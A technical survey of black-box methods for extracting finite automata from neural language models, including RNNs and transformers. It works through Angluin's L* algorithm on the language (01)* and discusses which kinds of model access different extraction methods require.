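# Black-box extraction of automata from language models, including transformers

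## Automata, language models and learning by queries

Black-box extraction is a family of methods for imitating a trained neural network, called the target, with a small automaton. An automaton consists of a list of states and a rule for moving between them, so a person can read it, a program can check its properties, and it takes very little compute to run. The target is much harder to inspect because its behaviour results from arithmetic on thousands or billions of numbers. The methods are called "black-box" because they use only the target's outputs, not its weights or activations. A program feeds chosen inputs to the target, records the responses and builds an automaton that would have responded in the same way.

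Most of the early targets were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one symbol at a time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extended one such method to language models. They said it would also work on transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, but tried it only on recurrent networks. How far this claim holds depends on how the algorithm uses the target's answers, which takes some definitions to explain.

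### Strings and automata

An alphabet, written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ, including the empty string ε. A prefix of a string is any run of consecutive symbols from its beginning, and a suffix is any run up to its end. For example, 011 has the prefixes ε, 0, 01 and 011 and the suffixes ε, 1, 11 and 011. A language here is a set of strings. The running example below is the language (01)*, where the star means "zero or more repetitions", so it contains ε, 01, 0101, 010101 and so on.

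A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set Q of states, an alphabet Σ, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA processes a string by beginning at the start state and following one transition per symbol. It accepts the string if the last state is accepting. Applying δ repeatedly gives the extended transition function δ̂, which takes a whole string and returns the state in which the DFA ends.

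Two states are enough to recognise the strings with an odd number of 1s. One state represents an even number of 1s so far, and the other an odd number. Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged. The language (01)* needs three states.

| State | On 0 | On 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | D | yes |
| B | D | A | no |
| D | D | D | no |

State B means that a 0 has been read but its matching 1 has not. State D is a dead state, so any string that reaches it will be rejected however it continues. Dead states are easy to overlook because authors often leave them out of diagrams, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) do in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*. D matters here because it is the state that the learning algorithm misses on its first attempt.

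Many DFAs can accept the same language, but the smallest one is unique up to the names of its states. Its states can be defined from the language alone. A continuation z separates two prefixes u and v if exactly one of uz and vz belongs to the language, and u and v are equivalent if no continuation separates them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a language is regular, meaning that some DFA accepts it, exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and that the minimal DFA then has one state per class. In (01)*, the prefixes ε and 01 are equivalent, as are 0 and 010, while 1, 00 and 0110 all belong to the dead class. The language of n 0s followed by n 1s, for any n, is not regular, because each number of 0s requires a different number of 1s, which gives infinitely many classes.

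The same idea applies to targets whose outputs are richer than yes or no. A behavioural state is a class of prefixes that get the same response from the target whenever they are followed by the same continuation. Because this definition refers only to responses, an algorithm can look for behavioural states without access to the target's internals.

### Machines with labels, probabilities and weights

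A Moore machine is a DFA whose states carry labels from a finite output alphabet instead of the two labels "accept" and "reject". In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) use (01)* to show that networks trained on the same language may be trained to imitate different Moore machines, depending on the task. The network may have to name the current state, decide whether a string is in the language, or predict which symbols could validly come next. The last task, called character prediction, requires one output bit each for 0, 1 and the end of the string.

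| State | State prediction | Membership | Character prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | accept | 101 |
| B | B | reject | 010 |
| D | D | reject | 000 |

After a complete string such as 0101, one may add a 0 or stop, so the entry is 101. The three columns have the same transitions but differ in how much a single output reveals. Under membership, B and D give the same output, and one has to try a continuation to tell them apart.

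A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) also has deterministic transitions, but each state has a probability distribution over what comes next, either a symbol of Σ or the end mark $. In this two-state example, reading a 0 always leads to state Y and reading a 1 to state X.

| State | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (start) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
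| Y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities along its path. For 01 that is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144. The state of this PDFA depends only on the last symbol, so it is no better than a table of symbol pairs. Other PDFAs can use two states to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which depends on symbols arbitrarily far back. No model with a fixed window of recent symbols can do that.

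In a weighted finite automaton (WFA), the state is a vector. The machine has an initial row vector α, a square matrix M for each symbol and a final column vector β. The value of a string is the product of α, the matrices for its symbols in order, and β. Any PDFA can be written as a WFA. For the one above, α is (1, 0) and β is (0.3, 0.1). The matrix for 0 has the rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.1), and the matrix for 1 has the rows (0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0). Reading 01 turns (1, 0) into (0, 0.6) and then into (0.48, 0), and multiplying by β gives 0.144 again.

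At each step of that calculation, only one entry of the vector is nonzero, because the PDFA is deterministic. In a general WFA, several entries can be nonzero, and the values need not be probabilities. For example, let α be (1, 0) and β be (0, 1), let the matrix for 0 leave the vector unchanged, and let the matrix for 1 have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The value of a string is then the number of 1s in it, which has no upper bound. Weiss and colleagues preferred to extract PDFAs partly because the usual way of learning a WFA can return invalid probabilities even when the target's are valid. A WFA is also slower to run, since each symbol requires a matrix multiplication, while a PDFA needs only a table lookup.

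### Language models as functions on prefixes

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over all strings. For extraction, it is more convenient to treat it as a function that maps a prefix to a distribution over the next symbol, including the end-of-string symbol $. The two views are interchangeable. The probability of symbol σ after prefix w is the total probability of all strings that begin with wσ divided by the total probability of all strings that begin with w. Multiplying the next-symbol probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. In practical models, the symbols are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the alphabet has tens of thousands of them. A PDFA also maps prefixes to next-symbol distributions, so it is the natural kind of automaton to extract from a language model.

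Recurrent networks and transformers compute the function in different ways. A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a fixed-length vector, its hidden state. At step t it combines the new symbol x with the previous vector, h(t) = f(x, h(t−1)), and a second function turns h(t) into a next-symbol distribution. This has the form of an automaton, with a start state, a transition function and an output for each state, except that the states are vectors of real numbers and there may be infinitely many of them. A transformer uses attention, which lets the computation at each position draw directly on all earlier positions, instead of carrying a single fixed-length vector from one symbol to the next. The information available to it therefore grows with the prefix. Adriaensen and Maene compare an RNN's recurrent connections to δ, which maps a state and one symbol to the next state, and a transformer's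 computation on a prefix more closely to δ̂, which maps a whole string to the state at its end.

### How L* learns a DFA

Finding the smallest DFA consistent with a fixed set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Learning the minimal DFA of an unknown regular language is much easier if the learner can choose the strings. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) studied this setting and introduced the algorithm L*, which uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query proposes a DFA, called the hypothesis, and the answer is either "yes" or a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the language disagree.

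L* stores the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. A set E of suffixes labels the columns, and prefixes label the rows. The prefixes in the upper rows form a set S and represent states. The lower rows are for every one-symbol extension of a member of S that is not already in S. The cell in row s and column e is 1 if the string se is in the language and 0 otherwise. Initially, S and E each contain only ε.

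If two prefixes have different rows, some suffix in E separates them, so they must belong to different behavioural states. Prefixes with equal rows may still belong to different states, because E may not yet contain a suffix that separates them.

Before L* can read a DFA off the table, the table has to pass two checks:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If some row does not, a transition leads to a state that S fails to represent, and L* moves the offending string up into S.
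- It is consistent if, whenever two members of S have equal rows, their rows stay equal after any one symbol is added to both. If they come apart after a symbol a, in the column for some suffix e, then L* adds ae to E as a new column, which tells the two prefixes apart directly.

L* then builds the hypothesis directly from the table. Each distinct row in the upper part becomes a state, and the row of ε is the start state. From the row of s, the symbol a leads to the row of sa. A state accepts if its row has a 1 in the ε column. Closedness ensures that each transition leads to a state, and consistency ensures that it leads to only one. If the equivalence query produces a counterexample, L* adds that string and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new cells and checks the table again.

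### A run on (01)*

The first three queries return 1 for ε and 0 for the strings 0 and 1. The table is not closed, because no member of S has a row consisting of 0. L* moves the string 0 into S and queries 00 and 01. The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two rows in S differ.

| Part | Prefix | ε |
|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions | 1 | 0 |
| Extensions | 00 | 0 |
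| Extensions | 01 | 1 |

The table has two distinct rows, so the hypothesis has two states. From the accepting start state, both 0 and 1 lead to the rejecting state. From the rejecting state, 0 leads back to the same state and 1 leads to the start state. This machine classifies every string of length two correctly except 11, which it accepts. The error arises because the machine merges B with D. Neither 0 nor 1 is in the language, and with ε as the only column, the table cannot record that 0, unlike 1, can be extended to a string in the language.

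The equivalence query returns 11 as a counterexample. L* adds 1 and 11 to S and queries the strings still missing from the single column. All of these entries are 0. The prefixes 0 and 1 are now both in the upper part of the table and have equal rows, but appending a 1 gives 01, which is in the language, and 11, which is not. The table is therefore inconsistent. The difference appears in column ε after appending the symbol 1, so L* adds 1 as a new suffix.

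| Part | Prefix | ε | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | ε | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| Extensions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Extensions | 111 | 0 | 0 |

The upper part now has three distinct rows. The row (1, 0) is state A, (0, 1) is state B, and (0, 0), shared by 1 and 11, is the dead state D. Reading off the transitions gives the three-state DFA from the beginning, and the second equivalence query confirms it. The run took 14 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

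### Why it stops, and what it costs

A genuine counterexample always forces a repair to the table, and each repair adds at least one distinct row. The table can have at most n distinct rows, where n is the number of states in the minimal DFA, because two prefixes in the same Myhill–Nerode class get the same answer for every suffix. L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries.

The number of membership queries is at most the number of cells in the table. Let k be the size of the alphabet and m the length of the longest counterexample. There are at most n − 1 counterexamples, and each adds at most m strings to S, so S has at most n + m(n − 1) strings. Including the one-symbol extensions multiplies the number of rows by at most k + 1, and there are at most n columns. Rows times columns therefore grows as kmn², the bound that the survey *Model Learning* (2019) gives for algorithms of this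 type. For (01)*, with n = 3 and k = m = 2, the product is at most 63, while the run above used 14 queries.

The factor m is a problem because the learner can't control how long the counterexamples are. A refinement by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire reduces it to log m. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, proves a bound of n²(1 + k) + n log m membership queries for this variant. The learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the stored prefix for the state that the hypothesis has reached at that point. The target's answer contradicts the hypothesis when nothing is replaced and agrees with it when everything is, so the answer must flip somewhere in between. A binary search finds where it flips, and the rest of the counterexample after that point is the suffix to add.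 For the counterexample 11, replacing the first 1 with the stored prefix 0 gives 01, which flips the answer from no to yes, so the learner adds the suffix 1.

All this depends on assumptions about the replies, some of which are safer than others when the replies come from a neural network. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L∗-Algorithm in Lean*, separated these assumptions in a computer-checked proof. If the language is regular and every counterexample is genuine, L* terminates, and its DFA is never larger than the minimal one. For the DFA to be correct, the equivalence query must also reject every wrong hypothesis. Checking that a counterexample is genuine is easy, because one can run the network on it. Guaranteeing that every wrong hypothesis is rejected is generally not possible. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, point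 out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program is equivalent to an automaton, so applications use an approximate check. A network's language may also not be regular. In that case every hypothesis is wrong on some string, and the DFA keeps growing for as long as the check finds counterexamples.

### Trees instead of tables, and labels instead of yes and no

Adding a column to the table requires a query for every row, even when the aim is only to separate two prefixes. *CALF* (2017), a general framework for algorithms of this kind, describes how Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani avoided this waste with a classification tree. Each inner node of the tree holds a suffix, and each leaf stands for a state. To find the state of a new prefix, the algorithm starts at the root, queries the prefix followed by the node's suffix, and takes the branch for the answer, repeating this until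 it reaches a leaf. This takes at most one query per inner node on the path. For (01)*, the root holds ε. A "yes" there leads to A, and a "no" leads to a node holding 1, whose answers separate B from D.

*Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) reports that on verification problems the tree algorithm usually needed a few more equivalence queries than the Rivest–Schapire table but far fewer membership queries. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) applies both algorithms to neural networks. It describes L* as closer to a breadth-first exploration and less dependent on finding good counterexamples. The tree algorithm needs n rounds for a DFA of n states. This was useful on targets that were not regular, because an automaton that grows in small steps makes it easy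 to stop early with a usable result.

L* needs only small changes to learn Moore machines. The cells hold output labels instead of 0 and 1, rows are equal when all their labels match, and the label in the ε column becomes the output of the state. The worst-case number of queries still grows as kmn², but richer labels can make a run much shorter. On (01)* with the character-prediction labels, the prefixes ε, 0 and 1 receive 101, 010 and 000, so the first column already distinguishes all three states. L* finds the right machine after seven membership queries, without a counterexample.

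### From clustered hidden states to queries

Researchers were extracting automata from neural networks well before anyone applied L* to the problem, and they did so by examining the networks' hidden states. In 1989 Axel Cleeremans and colleagues noticed that the hidden states of a small RNN trained on a regular language form clusters that correspond to the states of an automaton for the language. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) built on this observation by dividing the output range of each of the network's N state neurons into q equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into q^N cells. A breadth-first search from the initial hidden state then fed symbols to the network, created a DFA state each time it entered a new cell, and stopped along any path that returned to a visited cell. Finally, a standard minimisation algorithm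 merged redundant states.

The result depended on q. Different values could give different DFAs from the same network, and several of these might fit all the training strings, so Omlin and Giles needed a rule of thumb for choosing among them. The number of cells was a worse problem. Their networks had at most eight state neurons, which give at most 256 cells at q = 2, but a hidden state with 500 entries gives 2^500. Although the search visits only reachable cells, the method did not scale to later networks. Other researchers grouped a sample of hidden states with clustering algorithms such as k-means, which gave smaller automata. They still had to fix the grouping before extraction began, and they could not detect later that it was too coarse.

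L* instead adds a state only when some string shows that it is needed. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, were the first to use a trained RNN to answer its queries. Membership queries only required running the network on the string. For equivalence queries, they compared the hypothesis with a rough partition of the hidden states and refined the partition only when a concrete input showed it to be wrong. Because this check used the hidden states, only the learner was black-box. For some networks, extraction risked going past 30,000 states, so they limited time or size. They also found RNNs with perfect scores on both training and test data that had not learned the intended language, and the extraction produced strings that these networks misclassified.

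Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed a probabilistic algorithm that builds an approximately correct DFA for a neural network used as a sequence classifier. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, extracted WFAs from networks that output numbers, using only queries.

L* is harder to apply to a language model than to a classifier. It can handle any finite set of labels, and each next-symbol distribution could in principle be treated as a label. But an RNN may give a slightly different distribution after every prefix, in which case no two rows are ever equal and the table never closes. In 2019, Weiss and colleagues addressed this by treating two probabilities as equal when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. They also filled the table with the probability of a string's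 last symbol given the symbols before it. The probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer, so the tolerance would have made all long strings look the same. The output is a PDFA. All their experiments were on RNNs. In a short note in the introduction, they say that the algorithm is agnostic to the structure of the target and can be applied to any language model, but they add a reservation about transformers: "in this case the analogy to PDFAs breaks down."

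## What it means to assume nothing about the internal representation

Weiss and colleagues returned to transformers in the conclusion of the 2019 paper, writing that the technique "does not make assumptions about the target model's representation" and works on any language model, including transformers. They did not repeat the reservation that the analogy to PDFAs breaks down.

The claim and the reservation are compatible because the reservation concerns a resemblance that the algorithm never uses. The algorithm only sends strings to the target and reads probabilities, so it runs on a transformer exactly as it runs on an RNN. Whether the analogy breaks down is a separate question. The resemblance still matters because it gives people a reason to expect a small automaton to fit.

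### Access, generality and presupposition

"No assumptions about the representation" can stand for three different properties of an extraction method:

- Access: the method reads only the target's outputs.
- Generality: the method runs unchanged on a target with a different architecture.
- Freedom from presupposition: the method succeeds whatever function the target computes.

An extraction method is black-box if the target network influences the automaton only through its outputs on the inputs the learner submits. One can test this by replacing the target with another network that gives the same output for every input. If the learner makes the same random choices as before, a black-box method must return the same automaton. A method that uses activations may return a different one, because two networks can compute the same function through different internal vectors. For instance, doubling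 every number in a hidden layer and halving the weights applied to it changes the activations but not the outputs. Under black-box extraction, a transformer and an RNN with identical outputs yield identical automata, so the automaton is no evidence of which network it came from.

A method can use only a model's outputs and still assume something about its architecture. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention-based models from their outputs alone, but the learner has to know in advance what kind of network it is dealing with. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, infers that black-box audits are agnostic to a system's inner workings because they do not look "under the hood". This is true of an audit that just records outputs, but not of a method that interprets them by assuming an architecture.

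A method can work on many kinds of network and still need access to their internals. Adriaensen and Maene point out that the 2018 method for RNNs works on any neural network that predicts membership in a language, provided that someone chooses a suitable space of internal vectors to serve as the network's states.

Weighted L*, the 2019 algorithm, has both access and generality, but no method is free of assumptions about the function. Consider a classifier that accepts exactly one string, which is 40 bits long. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, so a learner that tries a million of them at random has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding the accepted string. If the learner misses it, every answer is "reject", and a one-state DFA that rejects everything fits all the evidence. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form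 of this problem. To establish that a property holds on every string in a set D, a sound black-box verifier needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of D.

The target in this example is simple, since a DFA with 42 states accepts exactly that string. L* would learn it quickly if given the string as a counterexample. Finding that counterexample from outputs alone is hard, and any method that uses fewer queries relies on an assumption about how the target classifies untested strings.

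### A ladder of access

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines black-box query access as the ability to submit prompts and receive outputs without access to the model's internals. The definition doesn't specify the form of the output, which could be a sentence, a yes or no, or a list of 100,000 probabilities. A learner can do very different things with each.

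The table below lists the possibilities roughly from least to most informative. The last column uses the two-state PDFA from earlier as the target. In that PDFA, reading a 0 leads to state Y and reading a 1 leads to state X.

| What the learner reads | What it can ask | Answer for the string 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | What comes next on this occasion? | perhaps a 1, then the end |
| Label | Which class does this string get, or which symbol is most likely next? | 1 |
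| Whole-string probability | How likely is exactly this string? | 0.06 |
| Next-token distribution or logits | How likely is each symbol after this prefix? | 0.1 for 0, 0.8 for 1, 0.1 for the end |
| Activations | What intermediate values does the target compute? | Y |
| Weights | How does the target compute its answers, and what would a change do? | all transitions and probabilities of the PDFA |

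Logits are the scores that a language model turns into probabilities in its last step. They carry the same information as the probabilities, except that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of access count as black-box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) put sampling probabilities in an intermediate class, "grey-box" access, together with input embeddings and neuron activations. By that definition weighted L* is a grey-box method. Work on automata extraction reasonably counts the probabilities as outputs, since the next-token distribution is what the language model computes for a prefix. A reply also depends on chance, because it results from sampling repeatedly from such distributions (*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model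 Checking*, 2026). Auditors also have good reason for their usage, since a company can sell the text and withhold the probabilities. Calling a method "black-box" is therefore too vague unless one also states which outputs it needs.

A learner that can read next-token distributions can work out everything higher in the table. It multiplies next-token probabilities to get the probability of a whole string, picks the most probable token to get a label, and samples tokens to get text. Going in the other direction is harder. For example, computing the probability that a string begins with 0 from whole-string probabilities would require adding up the probabilities of infinitely many strings. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024) estimates it from finitely many. Its learner arranges the queried strings in a tree, sums the probabilities in each branch,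 and rescales the sums so that the probabilities at each node total 1.

In a simplified version on the two-state PDFA, the empty string has probability 0.3, so the strings beginning with 0 or 1 share the remaining 0.7. Among strings of length one or two, those beginning with 0 have a total probability of 0.21 and those beginning with 1 have 0.039. Dividing 0.7 in that ratio gives estimates of 0.59 and 0.11, where the true values are 0.6 and 0.1. Using only strings of length one would have given 0.47 and 0.23. On ten networks from the 2023 TAYSIR competition in model extraction, Baumgartner and Verwer obtained PDFAs with 10 to 91 states. The winning entry had a smaller error on every one of these networks but used 55 to 1,412 states.

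Sampled text gives the learner much less information per query than the next-token distribution. A single query that returns the distribution gives a token's probability directly. If the learner can choose the prefix but sees only one sampled token per query, estimating that probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries with the same prefix, by Hoeffding's inequality.

If the learner cannot choose the prefix either, even checking a finished automaton takes many samples. Agarwal and colleagues propose a test of whether a model and a known weighted automaton define nearly the same distribution, using only independent samples of the model's text. The number of samples grows at least as fast as k/log k, where k is the number of strings up to a cut-off length. k is about two million for two symbols and a cut-off of 20, and about 125 trillion for 50,000 tokens and a cut-off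 of only three. They have not run the test on a real transformer.

Activations, unlike outputs, let a learner examine the representation directly, but the results need careful controls. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol from each. X grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters and compared the transitions between clusters with those between the four true states. When the visible symbols gave strong clues to the state, the mismatch was 0.114, compared with 0.379 after shuffling the cluster labels. An untrained transformer of the same design scored 0.120, so nearly all of the apparent state structure was present before training. With weaker clues, training did reduce the mismatch, from 0.271 to 0.221.

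### What the published methods read

The output-only approach is older than weighted L*. In 2018, *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* presented a method for any black box that assigns a real number to a string. The paper criticised all earlier work on extracting DFAs from RNNs for looking inside the network. Its method chooses a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, queries the black box on every combination, and computes a WFA from the resulting table of numbers.

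Weighted L* uses only the network's output probabilities, never its hidden states, both to fill its table and to answer equivalence queries. For the equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues sampled up to 500 strings from the network and the hypothesis and compared the two models' next-token distributions after every prefix.

Muškardin and colleagues also used only outputs, and they tested the method on both transformers and RNNs, which is direct evidence that it is general. For classifiers, they used the output labels. For networks that output a number, they collected the outputs on a set of known strings, sorted them and divided them into groups of equal size. They then assigned each new output to the group with the nearest mean, so that L* could work with a finite set of labels instead of a continuous range. They used between 10 and 200 groups, depending on the network.

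The 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues fails the swap test because its equivalence queries depend on a partition of the RNN's hidden states. Suppose two prefixes lead to the same cell of the partition but to different states of the hypothesis. The algorithm finds a suffix that separates those two states, appends it to both prefixes, and runs the network on the resulting strings. If the network's output differs from the hypothesis's on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the partition was too coarse, and the algorithm splits the cell. The algorithm therefore checks every counterexample against the network's output, but the hidden states determine which strings it tries and when it stops looking.

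Adriaensen and Maene kept this procedure and replaced the RNN's hidden state with the transformer's activations just before the output layer.

In the abstract of *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) describe the transformer as a black-box system and, in the same sentence, say that they track its internal latent representations. They studied BERT-type transformers, which place a special marker at the start of the input and classify the whole string from the final vector at that marker. They trained a surrogate RNN both to give the same labels as the transformer and to end each string with a hidden state close to the marker's vector. They also copied the weights of the transformer's classification layer into the surrogate and froze them. Then they applied the 2018 method to the surrogate.

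This method needs activations and weights, so it is not black-box in any of the senses above. It also puts a surrogate model between the transformer and the automaton. L* queries the surrogate, so wherever the surrogate's answers differ from the transformer's, L* learns the DFA from wrong answers. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA's states correspond to the surrogate's internal vectors instead of the transformer's.

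| Method | Read to fill the table or tree | Read to test the hypothesis | Output-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | labels | hidden states and labels | no |
| *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, 2018 | one number per string | no equivalence query | yes |
| Weiss and colleagues, 2019 | last-token probabilities | next-token distributions | yes |
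| Muškardin and colleagues, 2023 | labels, or numbers in groups | the same | yes |
| Baumgartner and Verwer, 2024 | whole-string probabilities | the same | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | labels from a surrogate RNN | the surrogate's hidden states and labels | no |
| Adriaensen and Maene, 2024 | labels | activations and labels | no |

### What output-only methods still assume

A method that uses only the target's outputs still makes five assumptions: the alphabet is finite and known, the target always gives the same answer to the same string, the learner can choose any prefix, one query does not affect the next, and some small automaton approximates the target's behaviour. A small network on a researcher's own computer automatically satisfies the first four, but a commercial chatbot can violate all five.

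The size of the alphabet matters because L* has to follow every symbol from every state. The alphabets in the 2019 experiments had at most 60 symbols. OLMo, an open language model, has about 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000 prefixes of length one and ten billion of length two. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) had the same problem in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* when they tabulated OLMo's responses to every combination of 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations. The full table would have had about ten trillion entries, so they kept only 50 likely next tokens for each continuation.

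Weiss and colleagues instead set a probability threshold, usually 0.01, and the learner does not follow tokens that fall below it. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or more after any given prefix, which keeps the search manageable. The automaton's predictions of what follows any other token are therefore only guesses. With a chatbot, the learner may not even know the alphabet, because users type text and the service splits it into tokens without showing them the result.

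Sampled replies are not repeatable, but L* records each answer once and treats it as a fact. Suppose a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two prefixes that belong to the same state should have equal rows, but in a table with ten columns their rows match with probability (0.9² + 0.1²)¹⁰, or about 0.14, so L* splits one state in two about six times out of seven.

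*L*LM* (2024) describes a system that asks a language model membership questions, restricts each answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure", and stores it. Storage prevents contradictory answers to the same question, but it also makes errors permanent, and the two rows in the example would still differ. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer helps if the errors are independent and the model's answers are not split close to 50/50. Reading the distribution instead of the reply prevents the problem.

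L* depends so heavily on free choice of prefix that this requirement is easy to overlook. In the run on (01)*, the learner had to query 11 and 110, which a perfect generator of (01)* never produces. Someone who only watched the generator's output could not find out how it continues after those strings. Weiss and colleagues cite a method that learns PDFAs from samples and needs about 13 million of them for a machine with two states and two symbols.

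Some targets appear to be efficiently learnable from queries but not from samples. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) consider noisy parity in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. In noisy parity, one bit indicates whether a secret subset of the other bits contains an odd number of 1s, but it is sometimes wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn this from samples. However, a very simple kind of language model can generate such strings, and a learner can learn models of that kind in polynomial time if it can submit any token sequence and read the next-token logits.

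With a chatbot, the learner can usually vary only part of the prefix. The operator usually places hidden instructions before the user's text, and the user often cannot write the beginning of the model's reply. The learned automaton therefore describes how the model behaves after those particular instructions.

Queries must leave no trace, so the target has to start afresh each time. A target that reports whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s, for example, answers "odd" and then "even" if the learner submits the string 1 twice without a reset, because by then it has read two 1s. The same problem arises when the learner sends a chatbot all its queries in one conversation, since each question and answer becomes part of the prefix for the next. Opening a new conversation for every query solves this, unless the product stores information about its users between conversations or the company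 updates the model during the extraction.

Even with perfect access to a network, there may be no small automaton to find. Muškardin and colleagues had full control over the eleven classifiers from the TAYSIR competition, and five behaved like DFAs with two to nine states. For another, a DFA with 200 states disagreed with the network on 0.12% of the test strings, and one with 7,708 states still disagreed on 0.075%. The researchers could not identify any structure in one network. The learner kept adding states until it was stopped, and letting it run longer did not produce a more accurate automaton.

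Natural language caused similar trouble in 2019. Weiss and colleagues had trained an RNN on English verbs, letter by letter. Weighted L* stopped at its size limit on this network, with 4,999 states, and the resulting automaton's most likely next letter differed from the network's at 30% of positions. A table of short letter sequences, built from five million of the network's samples, differed at 10%, but it had 186,601 entries, so it was not a small summary.

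Other methods assume something weaker than a small automaton. Golowich and colleagues found that a table of a language model's logits, with beginnings of texts as rows and continuations as columns, is close to low rank, meaning that every row is approximately a weighted sum of the same few rows. They found this in a wide range of modern models without referring to the architecture. The pattern is absent when training starts and appears early in pretraining, so it is a property of the learned function, not of the architecture. Their theoretical guarantee, however, requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank. In the language model they measured, it fell only as the power 0.1, so halving the error takes a rank about a thousand times higher.

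## How a transformer can have states without a recurrent memory

An output-only method works when a small automaton approximates the target's behaviour. In an RNN, the hidden vector obviously corresponds to the automaton's state. A transformer carries no such vector from one symbol to the next. In 2024, the two groups that adapted the 2018 method to transformers disagreed about whether this difference matters. Defining a state only by outputs settles most of the dispute, but it doesn't guarantee that there are few states.

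### The Myhill–Nerode theorem for any function on strings

The Myhill–Nerode theorem extends from languages to any function f that gives an output for every string, such as a label or a next-token distribution. Two prefixes u and v are equivalent if f(uz) = f(vz) for every continuation z, and the equivalence classes are the behavioural states of f. A finite Moore machine can compute f if and only if there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Below, [u] denotes the class that contains u.

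The proof makes each equivalence class a state of the machine. If u and v are equivalent, then so are ua and va for any symbol a, because following ua with a string z is the same as following u with az, and likewise for v. The rule "from [u], the symbol a leads to [ua]" is therefore unambiguous. If the start state is [ε] and each state [u] has the label f(u), the machine outputs f(w) after reading any string w.

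No machine can have fewer states than there are classes. According to the *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019), a DFA has no memory beyond its current state. The same is true of a Moore machine. If two prefixes lead to the same state, the machine must give the same outputs for both after every continuation, so prefixes from different classes need different states.

For a language model, f(u) is the next-token distribution after u, and the machine is a PDFA. A PDFA can therefore reproduce a language model exactly if and only if the model has finitely many behavioural states, whatever its architecture.

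### The same three states from a different computation

A DFA for (01)* reads one symbol at a time and moves between the states A, B and D. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) defines the same language without states. A string belongs to (01)* unless it begins with 1, ends with 0, contains 00 or contains 11. The empty string passes all four checks. A program can run the checks in any order, or all at once, without recording a state.

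| Prefix | Failed checks | Answer | Answer after adding a 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | none | accept | reject | A |
| 01 | none | accept | reject | A |
| 0 | ends with 0 | reject | accept | B |
| 010 | ends with 0 | reject | accept | B |
| 1 | begins with 1 | reject | reject | D |
| 0110 | ends with 0, contains 11 | reject | reject | D |

Ending with 0 is a fault that the next symbol can repair, but the other three faults are permanent. Every prefix has no fault (A), only the repairable fault (B), or at least one permanent fault (D). L* would build the same DFA from this program as from an RNN that had learned the language.

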